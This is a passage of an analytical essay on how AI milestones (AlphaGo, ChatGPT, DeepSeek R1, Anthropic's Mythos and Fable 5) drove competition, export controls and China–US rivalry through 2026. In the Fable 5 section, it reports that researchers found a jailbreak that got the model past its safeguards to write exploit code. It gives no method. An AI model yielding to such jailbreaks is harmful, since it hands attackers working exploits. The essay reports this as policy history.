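Other measures came between the match and the plan, including a three-year programme for the AI industry in May 2016, which grew out of the government's 2015 "Internet Plus" initiative. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published the plan. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai concludes that officials in all likelihood already knew AI was a priority. He sees the plan as partly an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of the field from other ministries and the scientific academies. Creemers and colleagues also see a ministry with waning influence behind the plan. A famous defeat at Go would have given such a ministry a useful argument for something it already wanted.

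In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI, and searches on Baidu jumped again. Ding reports that some analysts found similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan, suggesting that its drafters had studied them closely. According to Kania, the reports received more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers thought the United States was about to launch a major national strategy, but it had not quite done so by 2019.

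The order of events suggests that AlphaGo and the American reports influenced different decisions. The approval to draft a plan came after the Seoul match and before the first report. But in the summer of 2016, months after the match, the government published a new list of 15 megaprojects, which receive substantial funding, and AI was not among them. Officials added "AI 2.0" as the sixteenth in February 2017, after the reports. This evidence is only suggestive, because the list may have been close to final when Lee Sedol lost, but it does count against the idea that the match changed China's priorities overnight.

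The plan's stated reasons are more consistent with a response to the American reports than to the match. Its opening section says that the major developed countries are making AI a national strategy and issuing plans for it, and also cites slower economic growth and an ageing population. It does not mention AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence, since the Soviet decree of August 1945 didn't mention Hiroshima either, and a cabinet might not want to admit that a board game had alarmed it. But Pan Yunhe, the engineer who led the research behind the plan, discussed AlphaGo openly. His *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* presents it as one of several advances, alongside IBM's medical software and Baidu's work on translation and smart vehicles.

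### What the match changed

China would very probably have produced a national AI plan within a few years even if Lee Sedol had won. Its technology companies, several ministries and some cities were already pushing for one, and the American reports would have appeared anyway. The match most plausibly affected the timing, by helping to get the drafting approved in mid-2016, and how much attention senior leaders gave to AI. A five-year plan for new industries still listed AI as sixth among 69 major tasks in 2016, and a year later the State Council issued a plan devoted to it.

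AlphaGo's effect on the budget is harder to judge. More attention from the leadership probably brought more money, but no published figure separates the spending AlphaGo added from what existing programmes would have spent anyway. Some critics say that megaprojects mainly repackage programmes that ministries already run.

There is little evidence that the match changed the content of the policy. State support for chosen companies, recruitment of scientists from abroad and a preference for home-grown technology all had precedents in earlier science plans, and American defence strategy first prompted the military's interest. The Soviet case was similar, in that Kurchatov already knew a bomb was possible and the news from Hiroshima mattered mostly to the people who controlled resources. By 2026 China no longer needed any such prompt to pursue the policy. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push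 to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes a new five-year plan that promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other technologies. Many researchers noticed the plan's confident tone, which is relevant to Chinese reactions to American AI later that year.

The 2017 plan is hard to call counterproductive from DeepMind's point of view. The company wanted to show that its methods were general and to interest others in them, and Chinese enthusiasm did not stop it from later predicting protein structures, work for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Google had more reason to be disappointed, because the Chinese authorities kept the match from being shown in China and then chose Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to build national AI platforms. But China was already blocking most of Google's services before the match, so AlphaGo can hardly have lost it the market. The plan was a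 setback mainly for Americans who wanted their country to keep its lead in AI, and they had not organised the match.

### A demonstration without a use

AlphaGo could only play Go. It had no military or commercial use, and DeepMind retired it from competition after Wuzhen. It gave officials in Beijing nothing to fear comparable to the atomic bomb, which had destroyed a city before Stalin signed his decree, or the bird flu experiments, which had produced viruses that could infect people.

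New technical information explains some of the reaction. The *Nature* paper had made the method public in January 2016, and the match showed that it was good enough to beat one of the best players alive, which surprised even DeepMind. But this information was equally available in every country, so it can't explain why the match caused a sensation in China while most Americans paid little attention.

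AlphaGo's effect depended on what the game meant to the people watching. Ding suggests that AlphaGo may have shown Chinese leaders a link between advances in AI and the standing of great powers. They also seem to have seen the winner as American. Its developers worked in London, but Google owned their company, and Kania writes that the victory highlighted how sophisticated "U.S. and Western AI" had become. If a European company had used the same algorithms to beat the world champion at draughts, the State Council would probably have taken little interest. A system that understood the algorithms but had no model of people would therefore find China's reaction hard to foresee.

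Even the military response depended on an analogy between Go and war. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes a Chinese military looking ahead to "intelligentized" warfare. Go is a contest of encirclement and patient positioning, and Kania explains that a machine's success at it could imply that machines might also help make decisions in war. The analogy is loose, because Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas commanders have to act on partial and often false information. The officers who met in April 2016 nevertheless discussed it within weeks of the match.

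## ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and the rival companies

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a chatbot built on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It had far more uses than AlphaGo. It could write essays and computer code and answer questions on almost anything, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. Within months, several of the world's largest technology companies had changed their plans in response.

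### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, is OpenAI's fullest statement of its reasons for releasing AI early. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of releasing systems, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

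OpenAI published this after ChatGPT had become famous, so it is imperfect evidence of what the company wanted in November 2022. OpenAI's older charter, which the company quotes in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), supports it on racing. In the charter, OpenAI expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

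OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did because of rumours about a rival chatbot, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the events. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its next language model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, chief executive Sam Altman heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had founded with a promise to put safety first. He told staff to prepare a competing product as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI was therefore already responding to competition before ChatGPT pushed other companies to race.

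Anthropic later said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. That delay became an example in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper on costly signals from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Costly signals are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to keep its word. *Decoding Intentions* says that Anthropic, by waiting, showed its willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. But the delay could only reassure rivals who knew about it, and Altman apparently heard that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that it was keeping the chatbot from the public.

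Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Axios (2023), media outlets reported that the paper was one source of the tension between the board and Altman, whom the board dismissed and then reinstated in November 2023.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract much attention. The software developer Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch as a "low-key research preview" that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice. Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from a Chinese technology site, reports that it reached 100 million users in two months and 1.2 billion a week by September 2026. Given how few users its staff expected, OpenAI is unlikely to have launched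 ChatGPT to frighten Google.

### What Google, Microsoft and Baidu did

Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter (2022) discussed the threat to Google in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* On 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) summarised a New York Times story that Google regarded chatbots as a "code red" threat to its search engine, although Google's executives were still publicly cautious about new AI features.

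| Date | Company | Step | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | Declares a "code red" | Years of research on language models |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces the chatbot Bard | LaMDA, a language model it had presented in 2021 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine | An OpenAI model, under a partnership dating from 2019 |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu | Presents the chatbot Ernie Bot | Its own Ernie language models, dating from 2019 |
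| 20 April 2023 | Google | Merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind | Both laboratories' existing staff and research |

Much of this was existing work that the companies released sooner. DGA Group, a consultancy, noted in early 2023 that Google was basing Bard on LaMDA and that Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were developing similar systems. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. They must have learned little from ChatGPT about how to build a chatbot, but their managers learned how many people wanted one.

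Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot, Bard, "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had many problems. Pichai has an interest in saying that the company was nearly ready. Google had already kept LaMDA from the general public for well over a year, and without a competitor it might have waited much longer.

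Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and a major investor in it, and OpenAI had supplied the model for the Bing chatbot, so the chatbot is a poor example of a reaction OpenAI didn't want.

The clearest examples of new work were at Google. Pichai "upended" the plans of numerous groups, and 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* describes managers reassigning teams to build AI prototypes and products. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google wanted generative AI within a few months in all major services with more than a billion users. Google also reportedly created a "green lane" to get AI products through its internal reviews faster. The green lane is better evidence of a harmful race than the launch dates, because the reviews existed to catch safety and ethical problems.

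The merger of the laboratories was also new and probably mattered more than Bard in the long run. The result, Google DeepMind, built the Gemini models. When Gemini 3 appeared in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. A year later OpenAI no longer had a clear lead. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026), another Chinese anniversary article, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above OpenAI's newest model on one widely used index, with a Google model close behind. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Google had the researchers, computers and money, but ChatGPT gave its management a reason to combine them.

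### The forecasts before GPT-4

OpenAI studied the racing problem before it launched GPT-4. In a short section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) called "Acceleration", OpenAI worries that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It calls these dangers "acceleration risk" and gives them as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

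OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters, whom it chose for their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The changes included its timing, how OpenAI communicated about it and how it sold the product. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, of which OpenAI names two:

- delaying GPT-4 by a further six months;
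- communicating about it more quietly than OpenAI had about GPT-3, its model of 2020.

OpenAI said it had learned from recent deployments that a quiet strategy may do little when people can easily use a new capability themselves. It named no product, but ChatGPT fits the description well.

A separate evaluation of international stability found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also identified many conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how that scientists share with each other, and existing export control agreements. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

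OpenAI reported predictions from the forecasters but no advice. It published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecasters expected waiting another six months to reduce the risk slightly or a great deal. Still, the predictions fairly clearly implied that a company wanting to avoid a race should wait.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, without waiting a further six months or keeping the launch especially quiet. It demonstrated the model in a live broadcast and offered it to paying ChatGPT users the same day, and Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on it for five weeks. OpenAI did withhold the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. This protected the method, but every rival could now see what such a model could do.

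There is a reasonable defence of the decision. Google had declared its code red three months before GPT-4's launch, Anthropic opened Claude to customers the same day, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later. A delay could not have prevented a race that had already begun, and OpenAI might have lost its lead without slowing anyone else. But that argument would justify almost any launch once a race is under way, and it applies poorly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in a hurry when the alternative was to wait about four months.

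### DeepSeek R1 and the American response

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024. Reuters reports that around the end of 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

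A week after R1's release, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it "essentially replicates" o1. OpenAI had shown users only o1's final answers and hidden its reasoning, so this looks like a good example of an existence proof helping a rival. It may not be a pure example, because there were reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of Western models. Amodei took no position on those reports.

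American investors were alarmed on Monday 27 January. Meyer (2025) reported that DeepSeek's innovations had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of US stocks. That evening, President Trump told Republican members of Congress that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump, 2025), shows that he also repeatedly called cheaper AI a positive development, because American companies could get the same result for less money.

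It is hard to find a policy that followed from the wake-up call. Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure days earlier, and had already revoked President Biden's AI regulations. In the wake-up call speech he also promised tariffs on foreign computer chips, but he cited the loss of chip factories to Taiwan, not DeepSeek, as the reason. The administration already wanted to win the AI race, and R1 gave it another reason to try.

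Altman's response was more specific. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported the praise in his post. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* also quotes the post, in which Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had already said in December to expect the model around the end of January. Altman's promise is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to look faster, but weaker evidence that it sped up.

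R1 had a more visible effect on openness. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download, whereas OpenAI kept its leading models on its own computers. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that by 1 February Altman had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new approach to open source. R1 was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI released two large language models for download that August, its first downloadable ones since 2019.

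None of this clearly worked against DeepSeek's aims. Amodei, who had read interviews with its researchers, thought they seemed like curious people who just wanted to make useful technology. A company that gives away its model presumably expects others to copy it. The American reaction that could have hurt DeepSeek was a tighter limit on the chips it could buy.

### The argument over chip controls

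The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this was a month before ChatGPT's release, so the policy was not a reaction to ChatGPT or R1. After R1, critics argued that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. Amodei's essay replies to these critics.

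Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about four each year. DeepSeek's V3, the earlier model on which it had built R1, came roughly a year after the American models it resembled. It was also somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much to train as the American ones would therefore have been exactly on trend, and in his view DeepSeek had not reached even that. The new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

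He then argued that cheaper training makes chips more valuable. If an improvement halves the cost of a model, companies tend to spend as much or more on a better one. The most capable systems would therefore still need millions of chips, which he expected to be decisive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips past the controls, but probably not millions.

The reasoning about scale is convincing, but the claim that the controls hadn't driven DeepSeek's innovations is less well supported. Amodei said that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of American companies, based on a report that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. He admitted that nobody could be certain of this figure. Many of the chips were reportedly H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, and engineers who have to use such chips have good reason to use computing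 power efficiently. Amodei was also a competitor of DeepSeek's and had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 appeared.

Both camps thus found support in R1 for what they already believed. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, as Amodei had wanted, but in July it said it would grant them. R1 may have contributed to the April decision, though it did not produce a lasting change in policy on that chip.

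### Cheaper models, public attention and regulation

The race also made access much cheaper, which OpenAI had said it wanted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Better methods and hardware made this possible, and competition gave companies a reason to pass the savings on to customers.

Governments also began to pay attention. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and in October Biden signed the executive order that Trump later revoked. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT made general-purpose models a central issue in the final negotiations. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that ChatGPT's success caused anxiety in China about both falling behind the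 United States and threats to the regime's ideology. The Chinese government responded with rules for generative AI. OpenAI had hoped for regulation, but these rules were intended partly to preserve domestic stability.

ChatGPT alerted the public about four months earlier than the assistant OpenAI had considered releasing in March 2023 would have. This early release gave society more time to adapt only if the race that followed brought later, more powerful systems forward by less than four months. If the race brought them forward by more, society had less time, contrary to OpenAI's main argument for the release. Nobody has measured how far the race brought those systems forward, but four months is a small gain to weigh against the reorganisation of Google's research and the rush of investment that followed.

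OpenAI's defenders can reply that months of experience with a weak system are more useful than the same number of months without one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls ChatGPT's release "a Rorschach test". People who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw the release as harmful, since practice with a chatbot would not prepare anyone for the jump, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

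OpenAI has since come to support an organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including slower development at the frontier when needed (*Built for broad benefit*). On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman called for limits on AI capabilities and stronger safety standards (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). The company would find it hard to slow down alone. 爱范儿 reported that week that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was still trying to raise $20 billion from investors who could now buy shares in Anthropic instead.

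## Claude Mythos in 2026: export controls and rival systems

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a model far more powerful than its first chatbot, which it had quietly held back in 2022.

### The announcement of 7 April

Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws and working out how attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

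Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. The company offered up to $100 million of free use for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

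Anthropic was unusually clear about the response it sought. In its announcement, it called for defenders to act quickly, other AI companies to help set security standards, and governments to help assess and reduce the risks. It also wrote that the new capabilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Chinese officials were unlikely to find this reassuring, especially as the announcement named China among the countries whose state-sponsored hackers threatened vital infrastructure.

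Anthropic also had commercial interests, and a claim that a product is too dangerous to release can both impress investors and alarm officials. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a blog post by the well-known security expert Schneier, called the project "a fantastic PR move". By June the company had filed confidentially to go public.

The company published technical details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that would let it prove later that it had known the details, without revealing them in the meantime. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026, they did not name the algorithms. Withholding details guarded against what Bostrom calls data hazards, but it could not prevent attention hazards, because the purpose was to draw attention to what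 such models could do.

Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but outside evidence partly contradicts him. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from the weeks after the announcement, suggests that Mythos's skill at exploiting flaws mattered more than its skill at finding them. Attackers had exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, because turning one into a working attack took experts a lot of time. Mythos could do that work by itself, possibly within minutes or hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, found that Mythos Preview was the first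 to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks.

### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. It had sought limits on how the military could use its models. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

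Mythos made officials want the company's technology again. According to Just Security, several agencies were soon bypassing the president's ban to test how the model could help with defence. One was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also reached agreements with three more companies to evaluate their models before release. But the administration was reportedly resisting a plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos.

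Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), links the rejection to concerns that David Sacks, the president's former chief AI adviser, had reportedly raised. BGR describes the version that Trump signed on 2 June as scaled back, but Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), calls the two versions nearly identical.

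The order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) deals largely with defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, which would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. The developer of a model that passed a threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this was voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one.

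The order does not mention Anthropic or Mythos, but there is good evidence that Mythos helped cause it. The administration had spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI, so the order was a departure. Anthropic said it had worked closely with officials as they developed the approach, starting soon after the April announcement. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, also treats Mythos as the reason for the change, but it overstates how strict the order is by describing the 30 days of voluntary access as federal screening. The order gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for in April, including an official role in testing and help for defenders.

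### Fable 5 and the directive of 12 June

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released a model of this class to the public.

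The public model was called Fable 5. A second model released that day, Mythos 5, had the same underlying system but fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it. When someone asked Fable 5 about a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how soon the release came after Anthropic had said no existing safeguards were good enough. The company said it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Internal and external testers, including the American and British governments, had also spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards.

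At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

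| Date | Government action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Directive against foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for certain trusted partners | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the controls | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

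The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same. All eight that it tested reproduced the exploit, including a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If this is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them very little that they did not already have.

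Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Officials may also have worried more about what a better jailbreak would release than about the flaws in the report. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a group linked to China would use such a jailbreak to reach Mythos, but nobody has confirmed these claims.

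Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that one of Anthropic's founders had met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction. Oddly, the model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government was evidently more comfortable letting a few approved users have a powerful tool than letting everyone have a weaker one.

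Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers.

The directive worked against Project Glasswing by taking Mythos 5 away from defenders three days after they received it. Some foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. For the approved American organisations, the interruption lasted about two weeks, which was probably little more than a nuisance in a project meant to run for years.

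### The legal instrument and the objections to it

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

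Mayer Brown considered both the letter's subject and its reach new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one.

The letter also treated access as an export. People who use Fable 5 send it questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also applied to all foreigners, although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn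 the letter.

Other critics objected to the procedure. The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained that it gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out one company, which led some people to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law with a transparent process. It argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one.

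These are serious objections, but they mostly concern the government's choice of policy tool. Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a basis in the public record. The administration had declined to create a licensing system for new models, so when officials decided that a model was dangerous, they could do little except send private letters. The government had promised in the executive order not to require licences for releasing models, but ten days later it demanded an export licence that had much the same effect.

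### 360 and the argument for cyber deterrence

Before mid-May, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused on the spot. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* summarises a New York Times report of this exchange. The request reportedly alarmed the US National Security Council.

On 24 June, while both of Anthropic's new models were offline, the Beijing company 360 Security Technology presented Tulongfeng, a tool that looks for software flaws, and Yitianzhen, a tool that automates defence. According to Quartz, 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed. Reuters could not verify these figures.

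Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder and a member of China's top political advisory body, conceded that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind the best American ones in basic ability. He said that 360 made up the difference by combining Chinese models with its own security knowledge and automated tools. He compared the American approach to training a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

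According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou justified the effort by calling Mythos's abilities "cyber-nuclear weapons". Zhou argued that mutual deterrence had prevented nuclear war, so China needed an equivalent to Mythos. Without one there would be "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws and China could not do the same to them. Zhou cited the June directive as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Two days after the speech, the United States restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only, which may have strengthened the argument in Beijing.

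The nuclear comparison is poor because a software flaw, unlike a missile, loses most of its military value once the software's owner installs a patch. A country can therefore protect itself by finding the flaws in its own software first, without threatening anyone. The worry about transparency makes more sense. Chinese users of common American or open-source software benefit from Glasswing's patches like everyone else, but nobody in the project was checking software that only China uses.

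Zhou's company also sells security products to the Chinese government, so it gains when officials are frightened. But there is some evidence that officials were frightened by Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that Beijing feared Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon. Officials also resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it for ordinary purposes. They were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, such as imposing sanctions and putting American AI companies on a list of restricted firms. These penalties would barely affect Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

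This is a good example of the security dilemma. Anthropic presented Mythos as a tool for defenders and gave it only to organisations it trusted, but attackers can use a tool that finds flaws as well as defenders can. China's own search for flaws looks no more defensive to US officials. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher on Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, notes that Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report flaws before publishing them to government agencies, which can use the flaws to break into foreign systems.

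### The call for a slowdown in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down, which Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that in the essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries.

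Chinese state media focused on those requests. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times said the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), another Global Times article, republished by People's Daily Online, attributed the proposals to a wish to hobble competitors. The foreign ministry also criticised the call for curbs, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

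The essay did contain the part that state media attacked, though they had an interest in ignoring the rest. The two requests fit together from an American point of view, because companies will be more willing to slow down if nobody can overtake them. But to Beijing they looked like an offer to stop the race while the United States was ahead and keep China from catching up. Alexandrov, the Soviet observer at Bikini, had objected to the Baruch plan for much the same reason.

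American officials were no more trusting. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China. In terms of Jervis's version of the stag hunt, each government was saying it would have preferred to cooperate but could see that the other was tempted to defect.

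The essay's call for restraint drew a hostile response from one of the two governments whose restraint mattered most. It is hard to attribute this response to Mythos, because Chinese officials had plenty of reasons to distrust Amodei before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model. He had called for tighter chip controls as early as January 2025, and had since accused the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models of training on Claude's outputs.

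### How much did Mythos cause?

360 was working on its tools before Mythos, although they look at first like a copy of it. In April, Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* described a study by Benincasa of the company's recent Chinese-language announcements. 360 had already claimed to have found close to 1,000 flaws with AI, including some in Microsoft Office. Its system had also helped it win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest.

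SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* gives a reason to doubt some of these claims, since Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one of the flaws. Benincasa thought 360's system was real but less capable than Mythos, and closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up individual stages of the work. 360 could not have built such a system in the days after 7 April. Mythos may have led the company to spend more on it, but no published evidence shows this. 360 clearly changed its sales pitch, and by June it was presenting the tools as China's answer to an American weapon.

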